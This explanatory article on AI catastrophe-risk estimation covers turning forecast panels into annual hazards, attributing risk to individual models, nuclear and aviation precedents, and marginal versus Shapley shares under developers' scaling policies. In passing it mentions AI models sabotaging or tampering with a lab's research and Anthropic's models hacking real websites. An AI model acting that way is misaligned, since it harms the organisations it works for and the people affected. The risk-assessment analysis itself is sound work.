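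The Code also lets a developer do less testing if it can show that its new model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the full assessment. This differs from marginal risk, which compares the world with the new model to the world without it. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full reports but need not publish everything in them, so a company could have given regulators a percentage that the public has not seen.

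### Panel forecasts and developers' ratings compared

The comparison below uses the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel and Anthropic's Risk Reports. Of the field-wide forecasts, the panel comes closest to addressing the risk from a single model. Of the developers' reports, Anthropic's come closest to addressing the risk from AI as a whole.

| | Panel's field-wide forecast | Anthropic's ratings |
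|---|---|---|
| Unit | AI from every developer, including models not yet built | One company's current models, including those only its staff use |
| Horizon | Fixed dates: the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100 | No stated end date; a new report every three to six months, though sabotage may lead to harm much later |
| Severity | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems and similar harms, with no fixed number of deaths |
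| Counterfactual | None: the total risk in the world as forecasters expect it to be | Risk over and above other developers' systems, and risk if all developers were like Anthropic |
| Assumed safeguards | Whatever companies and governments are expected to do by the date in question | The company's present safeguards |
| Form | Percentages, reported as the median of many forecasters | Words such as "very low" and "low", agreed within the company |

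## The case for dividing a field-wide forecast down to one model

People are exposed to the risk from every developer's AI models at once, and a field-wide forecast estimates that total. The argument for dividing the forecast is that the risks from separate models, present and future, must add up to the total, together with any risk from the way models and institutions interact. Anyone who accepts a panel's forecast therefore has a fixed amount of risk to divide among these sources, and can check whether developers' claims fit within it.

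Suppose ten developers each put the chance that their current models cause a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, which each could reasonably call very low. Together, the estimates add up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 0.45% by the end of 2030. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 9 survey gave 0.3% for all AI by 2030, including models that don't exist yet, so the developers and the panel could not all be right. If each developer had instead said 1 in 10 million, nearly all of the panel's risk would have to come from other sources, and it would be reasonable to ask what those sources are.

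An outsider can use this method to check a developer's risk assessment without seeing internal tests or first listing every route to disaster. The assessment covers the threats that the developer's staff thought of, whereas forecasters can allow for threats that nobody has thought of in their total. The method would also give a number to compare with descriptions such as "very low".

### From a deadline to a yearly rate

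The conversion takes four steps: matching the outcome, turning the forecast into an annual hazard, isolating the part due to present models, and dividing that part among them. The result is an *attributed share*, the part of a total risk that a stated rule assigns to one model. It may differ from the model's marginal risk, because users of a withdrawn model may switch to a competitor.

Matching the outcome means choosing a forecast that defines harm much as the developer does. For Anthropic's Risk Reports, the closest definition is Wave 9's "global catastrophe", though the match is loose because Anthropic gives no death toll.

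To find the annual hazard, suppose it stays constant at *h*. The chance of getting through *T* years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *h*)^*T*. If the forecast probability over those years is *P*, it follows that

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, ran the same arithmetic in the other direction for natural pandemics. Four pandemics in the past 100 years imply a hazard of 4% a year, which gives a 33.5% chance of at least one in ten years (1 − 0.96¹⁰). The six forecasters started from this constant hazard and adjusted it for what they believed had changed. Their estimates ranged from 10% to 30%, all below the figure implied by the historical rate.

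AI catastrophe has no historical rate, so *P* has to come from the panel's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the earliest deadline only as "by 2030". The panel answered in the middle of 2026, so if the deadline is the end of 2030, the forecast covers 4.5 years. The median expert's 1% under rapid progress then becomes 0.22% a year, and the 0.08% under slow progress becomes 0.018%. If the deadline is the start of 2030, the forecast covers 3.5 years and the rates rise to 0.29% and 0.023%.

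The same formula gives a rate for each later period, if the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 also run to the end of those years.

| Annual hazard of AI catastrophe implied by Wave 9 expert medians | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 | Spread evenly, mid-2026 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% | 0.027% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.067% | 0.086% | 0.062% | 0.069% |
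| Rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% | 0.14% |

Up to 2030, the annual risk under rapid progress is about twelve times the risk under slow progress. Spreading the 10% forecast for 2100 evenly over the years until then gives 0.14% a year, which understates the risk under rapid progress before 2050 and overstates it afterwards. Someone assessing a model in use in 2026 should therefore start from the 2030 forecast, even though the 2100 forecast gets more attention.

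Each row of the table combines three forecasts as if one person had made them all, but perhaps nobody did. In a hypothetical panel of three, Ann gives 0.1% by 2030 and 8% by 2050, Ben gives 1% and 2%, and Carla gives 3% and 5%. The medians are 1% and 5%, the same as Wave 9's under rapid progress, and subtracting one from the other gives an increase of 4 percentage points. But the forecasters' own increases are 7.9, 1 and 2 points, with a median of 2, so subtracting the medians doubles the typical increase. This effect may explain why the slow-progress hazard in the table more than doubles after 2030 and then falls back, or that pattern may reflect what the experts believe. The Institute could settle the matter by calculating each respondent's yearly rates and publishing the medians.

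The definition of catastrophe also makes the dates a little less precise. Deaths can accumulate over five years, so a disaster that begins in 2029 might not cross the threshold until the 2030s.

### From the field to ten models

The large panels did not split the hazard between models already in use and later ones, but the Institute's dashboard provides one indirect clue. The AI models on it forecast a risk of 0.01% within twelve months and 0.47% by 2030. The second figure is about 0.11% a year, so on these forecasts the coming year is roughly a tenth as dangerous as the average year up to 2030. This only weakly supports assigning a tenth of the hazard to present models, because new models will arrive during the next twelve months and some present ones may still be doing harm after that.

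As an illustration, assume that present models account for a tenth of the annual hazard and that there are ten of them, all equally dangerous. Neither assumption rests on a measurement. The calculation is

attributed share = annual hazard × fraction due to present models × the model's weight

Under rapid progress, the annual risk for each model is about 2 in 100,000 (0.22% × 1/10 × 1/10). Under slow progress, it is about 2 in a million, and without an assumption about the pace of progress, it is about 7 in a million. If present models accounted for the whole hazard, all three figures would be ten times as high.

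The number of models depends partly on how they are counted. Dividing the forecast among five models instead of ten doubles each share, and dividing it among fifty cuts each share to a fifth. A company that sells a large model, a smaller and cheaper one, and a version for programmers could count them as one model or three. Counting three would let it report a third of the risk for each. Dividing by developer would remove that incentive, though developers also differ greatly in size.

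Equal weights are hard to defend. If models are weighted by use, one with 40% of the market is assigned a risk of about 9 in 100,000 under rapid progress, and one with 2% is assigned 4 or 5 in a million. Weighting by use makes sense for accidents, which become more likely the more often people rely on a system, but less sense for help with weapons, because the most capable one or two models might account for nearly all of that danger. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 has few users, so it would get almost no weight by use, but it could get one of the largest weights by capability. However, weighting by capability alone gives a developer no credit for good safeguards.

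The ratio between the highest and lowest results each choice produces shows how much that choice matters. The ranges in the last three rows are illustrative.

| Choice | Alternatives | Highest result ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "by 2030" | End or start of the year | 1.3 |
| Period for averaging, under rapid progress | To 2030 or to 2100 | 1.6 |
| Pace of progress, to 2030 | Rapid or slow | 12.5 |
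| Number of equal models | 5 to 50 | 10 |
| Weight of one model among ten | 2% to 40% | 20 |
| Fraction of hazard due to present models | 1% to 100% | 100 |

The fraction due to present models adds the most uncertainty and has the least evidence behind it. If there are ten models, the choices of pace, weight and present fraction can together change the answer from about 4 in 100 million a year to 9 in 10,000, a factor of 25,000. The forecasters also disagree more than the median shows. The two camps in the Institute's adversarial collaboration ended with medians that differed by a factor of about 170, and changing the weights does not reduce that gap.

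Even so, anyone who accepts the total hazard of 0.22% a year cannot consistently put a current model's share above that. The total sets no minimum, so the model's share could be 4 in 100 million a year, or ten thousand times that, and still be consistent with the panel's forecast. People who suspect developers of understating their risk need a minimum, and to get one they would have to defend a particular value for the present fraction.

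### The same steps for lesser harms

Wave 9's question about lesser AI-driven disasters is closer in severity to the legal definitions of catastrophic risk. Its probabilities are also larger, so using the hazard formula instead of simple division matters more. Dividing the median expert's 62% by the 24.5 years to the end of 2050 gives 2.5% a year, but the constant hazard that produces a 62% chance is 3.9% a year. Simple division gives too low a figure because it ignores that only the first such event counts. Superforecasters' 70% implies a constant hazard of 4.8% a year.

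The experts' dates allow a nearer-term estimate. Multiplying 62% by the 25% chance that the event comes by 2031, if it happens at all, gives 15.5%, or about 3% a year if "by 2031" includes all of that year. This step combines two medians, which has the same drawback as before. The result is about 45 times the hazard of a global catastrophe up to 2030, when neither forecast assumes a particular pace of progress. Starting with the wrong outcome would therefore distort a per-model share more than most of the later choices would.

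If ten present models together accounted for a tenth of the hazard, in equal parts, each model's share would be about 3 in 10,000 a year. A tenth is probably too low, because infrastructure errors and cyberattacks don't require AI that surpasses people at everything. If present models accounted for half of the near-term hazard, each model's share would be about 15 in 10,000 a year.

Even this division assigns all of the risk to models. If a power company connects an AI system to its grid without adequate checks and people die, the company bears some of the responsibility, so a sensible rule might assign part of the risk to deployers before dividing the rest among models. The result would also not be the probability of a catastrophe as defined in California's SB 53, which covers fewer causes than the forecast does and sets a financial threshold one hundredth as high.

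### Aviation: dividing a limit

Aircraft designers have used a number obtained by top-down division for about half a century. The usual limit is an average probability of one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely. The US Federal Aviation Administration traces that figure to Concorde in an appendix to its *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

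In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours. They attributed roughly 10% of those accidents to faults in the design of the aircraft's systems, rather than causes such as operational errors. They reasoned that new designs should do no worse, so all system faults together should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Analysing every system on an aircraft to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that a systems failure could be catastrophic in no more than 100 ways and gave each an equal share of the total, which was one in a billion flight hours.

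This closely resembles the AI calculation, which also isolates one part of the total and divides it by an assumed count. *System Design and Analysis*, by the Joint Aviation Authorities, a former association of European national regulators, says that the number 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The 10% had better support, since investigators had real accidents to classify. No comparable evidence supports the illustrative tenth for present AI models.

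However, regulators set one in a billion as a limit, not as an estimate of how often each failure happens. A manufacturer must show separately that its design meets the limit. The FAA warns that the figure applies only to "statistically controllable" hazards and is neither a goal nor an expectation for the accident rate. A manufacturer cannot rely on the calculation if experience shows that the failure happens, and no single fault may lead to catastrophe, however improbable. The agency has kept the values because aircraft designed to them, under all these rules, have proved acceptably safe in service.

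Aviation is therefore a better precedent for dividing a risk that society has agreed to accept than for dividing a forecast. A government could decide how much annual risk of AI catastrophe to tolerate, allot part of it to each developer and require each to show that it stays within its share. A panel's median forecast could inform that decision, but a forecast of 0.22% a year doesn't mean that anyone finds that risk acceptable.

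### Nuclear power: checking estimates against accidents

To estimate how often a particular nuclear plant will suffer core damage, engineers list chains of failures and combine the failure rates of the parts. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared such estimates with the record of the whole industry. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had operated for a combined 15,247 years. Raju counted core damage at eight commercial reactors, or about one accident for every 1,900 reactor-years. The estimates quoted for three newer designs were between 1 and 7 in 10 million per reactor-year.

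If the true rate had been 1 in 10 million, the expected number of accidents over the entire record would have been 0.0015. Using assumptions that favoured the industry, Raju calculated a probability of 4 in a trillion trillion that the true rate was that low. He stressed that the exact value depends on his model. He thought the data were too sparse to establish the true rate but sufficient to rule out an extremely low one.

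The 2011 Fukushima disaster shows how an estimate built from parts can come out too low. The site had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing twelve together would be about 1 in 100 billion. But a tsunami disabled twelve at once. An accident count reflects such common causes even if no analyst foresaw them, and this is the best argument from nuclear power for working from the top down.

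Staff at the American nuclear regulator defended the plant-by-plant method in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). They compared several published accident rates, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000 per reactor-year, with estimates for 61 American reactors, from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000. They object that a worldwide count treats reactors as identical in design and operation and unchanged over time. The highest rate came from one family of boiling-water reactors, which had three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years. All three were at Fukushima, but the calculation treated them as independent. Operators had also modified many plants after earlier accidents and analyses of hypothetical ones. Siu and colleagues consider worldwide counts too coarse for decisions about a particular plant, but "not entirely devoid of value", because a large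 discrepancy can prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because Raju was testing claims of less than one accident in a million reactor-years for new designs, while the estimates for the American plants average about 5 in 100,000. The United States had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Siu's team calculates that this is compatible with rates from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000, a range that includes the American average. A more serious objection to Raju's argument is that the reactors may not be exchangeable, since none of the eight accidents involved the new designs. He replies that even an exponential improvement in safety could hardly reconcile the record with the claims.

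Siu's team also added up the plant estimates, which is close to what a top-down check of AI developers would involve. The sum was a 0.5% annual chance of core damage somewhere in the United States, or about 5% over ten years. Studies from the 1990s had given a figure twice as high. The total fell partly because operators had improved their plants and partly because analysts had changed their models. If AI developers published probabilities and the sum fell from one year to the next, outsiders would have to find out how much of the fall came from lower risk and how much from changes in the analysis.

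### Why the precedents carry over poorly

Aviation and nuclear power both had many similar units, accidents to count, and designs that stayed in service for decades. Investigators could say what share of accidents came from aircraft systems because they knew why earlier aircraft had crashed. Worldwide operating experience with reactors was enough to discredit a claimed accident risk of 1 in 10 million, though Raju found that India's reactors alone had not run long enough to support any strong conclusion about future accidents there.

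AI has had no catastrophe on the scale that the panels forecast, so there is no observed total to divide. The record of safe operation is also too short to set a useful upper limit on the rate. Ruling out a rate above 2 in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Ten models would need 15,000 years to accumulate them, assuming that all their years were comparable. The model-year is itself a doubtful unit, because it can mean a year of use by hundreds of millions of people or by a few hundred employees.

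The years would not be comparable, either. Reactors changed slowly enough that engineers could argue about whether old accidents were still relevant, whereas the models Anthropic assessed in August 2026 were different from the one it had assessed in February. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus on advanced AI to the speed of technical change. It notes that other researchers have adapted risk methods from nuclear power and aviation, but that the use of established methods for advanced AI remains limited. Models from different companies may also share training data and weaknesses, so that one technique for evading safeguards works on several of them. Their risks would then be correlated, like those of generators in the path of the same wave.

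Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) exempted software from the numerical method. The JAA considered it infeasible to know the number and kinds of errors left in a program after testing, so it relied on standards for how companies develop the software. That difficulty applies at least as strongly to AI models, because their behaviour comes from training, not from instructions a programmer can inspect line by line.

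Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) estimated the frequency of nuclear reactor core melts from limited operating experience that included near misses. They treated the estimate in an official safety study as an expert's opinion and combined it with their own using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The official figure's influence on the result depended on its credibility, and their model of credibility took account of the study's critics. A calculation for AI could similarly start with a panel's forecast and revise it using a developer's "very low" risk estimate, treated as testimony from a well-informed but interested party.

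Near misses would be harder to include. After a reactor incident, the American nuclear regulator uses a model of the plant to calculate how likely the incident was to end in core damage. To do the same for the three times Anthropic's models hacked real websites, an analyst would need to know the steps by which such a break-in could lead to mass death, and how probable each step is.

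## The dispute over marginal and industry-wide risk

Dividing a field-wide forecast among models gives each one a share of the total risk. A company deciding whether to release a model often considers its marginal risk instead, meaning how much the release would change the total given that other companies' models exist anyway. Some developers and researchers consider marginal risk the right basis for release decisions, while critics think it lets every company call its own contribution small as the overall danger grows. The dispute affects whether a panel's forecast can be used to check a developer's figure, because marginal risks do not have to add up to the total.

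### The case for counting only what a model adds

The comparison became prominent in the debate over open models, which anyone can download and modify. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the relevant question is how much an open model raises the risk of misuse above what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. For example, a model that explains how to obtain a dangerous virus adds little risk if a volunteer with a search engine can find the same explanation as quickly. They proposed six steps: identify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They found existing research insufficient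 to show how much open models added to the risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Developers have applied similar reasoning to their rivals. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then invest heavily in persuading the American government to act.

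The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements in that field. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

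In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and made the behaviour of other companies central to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, presents the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. The company had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that the risk from all developers together is what matters to society. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

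This claim is stronger than the claim that a careful developer adds little risk. Suppose the annual risk from all AI is 1.00% with the careful company's models in use, but would be 1.02% if the company paused, because its customers would move to careless rivals. The marginal risk of its models is then −0.02 percentage points, even if they account for some of the 1.00%.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new policy, argues that a company that paused alone would look alarmist, and that some competitors close behind it would see the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He accepts that a pause could be right in some future circumstances but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance, because they depend on the political climate and on what evidence of danger other people would find convincing. He also thinks regulation strong enough to keep the risks low is unlikely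 for now. When he defended the change in February, he did not think the risk from existing systems was high.

The practical effect is clearest for safeguards that Anthropic doesn't yet have. According to GovAI, the company used to plan a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors didn't adopt something similar. It now plans a lower level and will raise it if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. For instance, security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model used to be one of the company's commitments and is now one of its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has not lowered the protections already in place.

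### Why critics distrust the comparison

According to GovAI, if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then relied on the exception for competitors' behaviour, it would have had an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Any policy that lets a developer proceed because it adds little risk creates the same incentive. Outsiders would find such a claim hard to dispute because it depends on the unreleased models and private safeguards of both the developer and its rivals.

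Even if ten companies are all honest, each can correctly conclude that stopping alone would change little, although most of the risk from their models would disappear if all ten stopped. Each company's comparison takes the other nine companies' behaviour as given. The comparison also treats a company's carefulness as fixed. A developer that loosens its safeguards to keep up with a careless rival becomes less careful, which weakens the argument that the world is safer with that developer at the frontier.

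GovAI nevertheless agrees that the collective action problem is real, and on balance it prefers an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. Its initial reaction was more negative, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. GovAI also argued that a company that believes in the collective action problem should press harder for regulation than Anthropic seemed to be doing in March 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) published policy recommendations, mainly for the US federal government. It argued that governments, industry and civil society need to work together to make society more resilient to biological and cyber attacks.

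### The safeguards offered in reply

Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own model adds little, it must also publish four analyses. They cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its judgement, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

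The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal reasoning plays "a major role" in the decision to proceed, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must explicitly approve it.

These provisions make it harder for Anthropic to use a small marginal risk to obscure a high total risk. But Anthropic must provide the extra analyses only once it has judged the industry-wide risk to be high, and the policy does not set a number for "high" or specify who decides whether marginal reasoning played a major role. As long as the company rates its risks as low, it can proceed without invoking the marginal argument. GovAI also expects that a report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk but defends deployment would cause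 less alarm than a pause would have.

The policy also includes promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions. It will also make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions apply.

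### Why marginal risks do not add up

Suppose two companies each have a model that could give a terrorist group all the help it needs. The chance of an attack is 1% a year if at least one model is available and zero if neither is. Withdrawing one model would not change that chance, because the group could use the other. Each model therefore has a marginal risk of zero, although the total risk is 1% a year.

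Now suppose the group needs both models, because only one can design the pathogen and only the other can plan the laboratory work. Withdrawing either model would reduce the risk from 1% to zero, so each has a marginal risk of 1%. The marginal risks add up to 2%, twice the actual risk.

The table adds two further cases. The last column gives each model's Shapley share, a way of dividing the total explained below.

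| What the harm requires | Total risk | Marginal risk of each model | Sum of marginal risks | Shapley share of each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | 1% | 0%, 0% | 0% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| Both A and B | 1% | 1%, 1% | 2% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| A and B cause harm independently, each with a 1% chance | 1.99% | 0.99%, 0.99% | 1.98% | 0.995%, 0.995% |
| A, together with either B or C | 1% | 1%, 0%, 0% | 1% | 0.67%, 0.17%, 0.17% |

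The sum of the models' marginal risks is close to the total risk when the models cause harm independently and the probabilities are small. In the last row the sum equals the total exactly, but only by coincidence, since B and C each have a marginal risk of zero even though the harm requires at least one of them.

Real cases of misuse probably involve partial overlap. For example, two equally popular models might together create a risk of 1%, and four-fifths of either model's malicious users might switch to the other if theirs were withdrawn. Each model accounts for half the risk by use, but withdrawing one would reduce the total by only a fifth of that half, or 0.1 percentage points. The two marginal risks add up to 0.2%, so the companies' figures would omit four-fifths of the total risk even if neither company had made a mistake.

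The overlap should differ among Anthropic's four threats. People who want help with a weapon can move from one company's model to another's, so marginal risk may be far below total risk. Sabotage inside a company seems closer to the independent case. If a laboratory switched to a rival's model, that model might also tamper with its research, but no determined saboteur would be moving from one model to the other in search of a way in.

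If developers' claims are marginal risks, an outsider therefore cannot check them against a panel's forecast by adding them up, as described earlier. Ten developers could each report a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and together exceed the panel's total without contradicting it, if the catastrophes they have in mind require several models at once. Ten reports of almost zero would not show that the panel's risk comes from elsewhere, because the models might be substitutes for one another. The sum is informative only if each developer estimates the chance of catastrophes that its own models cause, and if all developers use the same rule to attribute catastrophes with several causes.

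A model's marginal risk, like its attributed share, still cannot exceed the total risk, because removing the model cannot bring the remaining risk below zero. This is a weaker check, and developers who describe their risk as very low are unlikely to fail it.

### What a Shapley division answers

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a rule from game theory for dividing a total into shares that always add up to it. To apply it to AI risk, an analyst imagines the models entering the world one at a time, records how much the risk rises as each one arrives, and repeats this for every possible order. Each model's share is its average increase across all the orders.

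If either of two models is enough for the attack, the first to arrive adds 1% and the second adds nothing. If the group needs both models, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1%. Each model comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets 0.5% in both cases.

The Shapley shares are the same in both cases, but withdrawing one model would not reduce the risk if either model is enough to create it, and would remove the whole risk if both are necessary. A Shapley share is therefore a kind of attributed share. It could help a government divide the cost of insurance among companies that jointly create a risk. A company deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how doing so would change the risk, which the Shapley share does not measure.

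The result also depends on how models are counted. If two companies each have one sufficient model, the rule assigns half of the risk to each company. If one company counts two versions of its model separately, and both are sufficient, each of the three models is assigned a third and that company's share rises to two-thirds. The rule would be harder still to apply to the whole industry. Ten models can form 1,023 combinations, and the calculation requires a risk estimate for every one. Forecasters already disagree widely about the risk in just one of these, the combination that includes all the models.

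### A baseline that rises with each release

Even if models never overlapped, small additions to risk could accumulate, because a developer measures marginal risk against a world already changed by earlier releases. Suppose every new model adds 10% to the risk left by the last. After ten releases, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its original level, so a risk of 0.1% a year would become 0.26%. After twenty-five, it would be nearly eleven times the original. Each developer can truthfully report a 10% increase, even though the tenth release alone adds about 24% of the original risk.

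OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits this somewhat. If OpenAI's safeguards let through 1% of dangerous requests and a rival's let through 10%, OpenAI could loosen its own only until they let through just under 10%. That could still be an almost tenfold increase for OpenAI's model. The requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully might not prevent this, because the people making those requests might already be using the rival's model.

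A fixed baseline avoids the drift because competitors' releases do not move it, and Anthropic uses one in two of its capability thresholds. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" can mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For automated research, the company asks whether AI progress has doubled in pace compared with both the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three generations of models.

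Both thresholds concern abilities or the speed of progress, so they do not fix the baseline for the risk ratings. A fixed baseline for risk would also have a drawback, because it would not isolate the latest model's contribution. In the example of ten releases, the world after the tenth is 159% riskier than the original one, but withdrawing the tenth model would not undo that increase. A developer could publish both the total increase in risk and the part its latest release is responsible for.

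### Risk that passes through competitors

A release can also change what other companies build. In its February report, Anthropic described three ways its work might speed up rivals. They might train their systems on its models' answers without permission, a practice called distillation. They might learn of its methods through leaks or by studying its products. Its commercial success might also attract investment to the field and encourage chipmakers to expand supply. Rivals could then build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's without equally good safeguards, even if the direct risk from Anthropic's models stayed low.

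Anthropic did not think it obvious whether faster progress raises or lowers overall risk. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and less time for governments to adapt. But it might preserve the lead democracies have over authoritarian states. It might also bring advanced AI while developers still use today's training methods, which the company considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. Advanced AI might also arrive before computer hardware becomes so plentiful that progress could accelerate further. Anthropic called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusion that the risks were low, but did not include them in the four ratings.

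thezvi is more certain that the effect is harmful. Writing about the August report, he adds that companies work harder when they are behind, and thinks that this has had a large effect on OpenAI in particular. In his view, Anthropic is hastening the arrival of powerful systems for which society is unprepared. The report did include a decision not to release the company's most capable model, Model 2. He suggests that worry about accelerating others may have been one reason, among several plausible ones. Axios reports that Anthropic is not slowing its development broadly, so keeping the model private limits what rivals can learn from it without removing the pressure to catch up.

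The indirect effect could easily be larger than the direct one. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% under rapid progress and 0.08% under slow progress. If one release made rapid progress one percentage point more likely and slow progress one point less likely, and the gap between the two forecasts were entirely causal, the release would add about 0.009 percentage points to the risk by 2030 (1% × 0.92 points). Dividing the risk equally among ten current models gives each about the same amount over that period under rapid progress, if the ten together account for a tenth of the hazard. The one-point shift is hypothetical, and the gap is probably not entirely causal, but the example shows that a careful study of what the model itself does could leave out half or more of its marginal risk.

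A developer's influence on its competitors also affects the choice of baseline. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If a competitor released a dangerous system partly because Anthropic had pulled ahead, the risk from that system was partly avoidable for Anthropic. Including all of that risk in the baseline would understate Anthropic's contribution.

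Some indirect effects reduce risk. Anthropic argues that a leading company can develop safety practices, make them cheap enough for others to adopt, and speak credibly to governments about what its models can do. In both February and August, it concluded that its continued work passes a cost-benefit test. thezvi finds some merit in these claims but thinks the benefits fall far short of what he had hoped, and notes that the company cannot judge its own case objectively. A forecasting panel would have no commercial stake in the answer, though its members would know less about the company.

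### Industry-wide risk as a match for a near-term forecast

A panel's near-term forecast seems closer to Anthropic's industry-wide absolute risk, the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, than to marginal risk. This is an inference from the definitions, not a use that Anthropic proposes. Both the forecast and the industry-wide risk cover all developers, so they still count a danger that two companies create in the same way. If either of two equally dangerous models is enough to create a 1% chance of attack, the industry-wide risk and the panel's total are both 1%, but each model's marginal risk is zero. The industry-wide risk also does not shrink because competitors' releases have already made the world more dangerous.

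An imagined industry of identical models is a worse match for the actual industry when different models complement one another. If every company's model could design a pathogen but none could plan the laboratory work, a group that needed help with both could not carry out its attack. The actual industry might also have models that can plan the laboratory work, and a developer that assumed all other models were copies of its own would miss this danger.

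Comparing the two figures also requires adjusting for how careful the other developers are. In a hypothetical industry, four equally popular developers have equally capable models. Two have safeguards as good as Anthropic's, while the other two let through five times as much harm. If malicious users spread themselves evenly, the actual risk is three times what it would be in an industry of companies like Anthropic. If they all choose the developers with weaker safeguards, it is five times as high. The actual risk could also be lower than in an industry of companies like Anthropic. thezvi thinks that Anthropic probably has the most capable models, and a world in which every company had a model as capable as Mythos 5 might be more dangerous than the present one, even with Anthropic's safeguards everywhere.

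The two estimates would also have to cover the same period. Even a forecast for 2030 includes several generations of successor models, so a better comparison would use the next twelve months and the models already in use. The panel and the developer would need a shared rule for counting sabotage in that period that leads to a catastrophe later. They would also need to use the same threshold for catastrophe and the same list of causes, and agree on how to treat cyberattacks and unintentional errors by AI systems.

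Anthropic would also have to use the word "absolute" more consistently. Its Responsible Scaling Policy also uses the word for the risk a threat still poses after the company's own safeguards, without mentioning the rest of the industry. An "absolute" rating could therefore describe one company's models or a whole hypothetical industry, and only the second corresponds to a field-wide forecast.

With those details settled, comparing the numbers could reveal a disagreement that comparing marginal risks would miss. Suppose Anthropic put the industry-wide risk at 0.01% over the next year. Correcting for the two careless developers in the illustration would raise that to between 0.03% and 0.05%. The AI models on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard put the chance of a catastrophe within twelve months at 0.01%, so the corrected figure would be three to five times their forecast. Different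 definitions of catastrophe could easily account for that. If Anthropic's estimate were 1%, the corrected figure would be several hundred times the forecast, and either the company or the forecasters would need to explain the difference.

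## The case for building a model's figure from scenarios

Outsiders can also check a developer's rating by listing ways the model might cause harm, estimating the risk from each and adding up the results, rather than starting from a field-wide total. A *scenario model* is an estimate that splits one route to harm into steps and gives each step a number.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the most detailed version of this approach for the research organisation SaferAI. They object that company safety frameworks limit what an AI model can do rather than the risk it creates. They also want claims that can be proved wrong. If a scenario model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise follows, its builders have to revise it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly", or a rating of "very low", is much harder to refute.

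### From a scenario to a number

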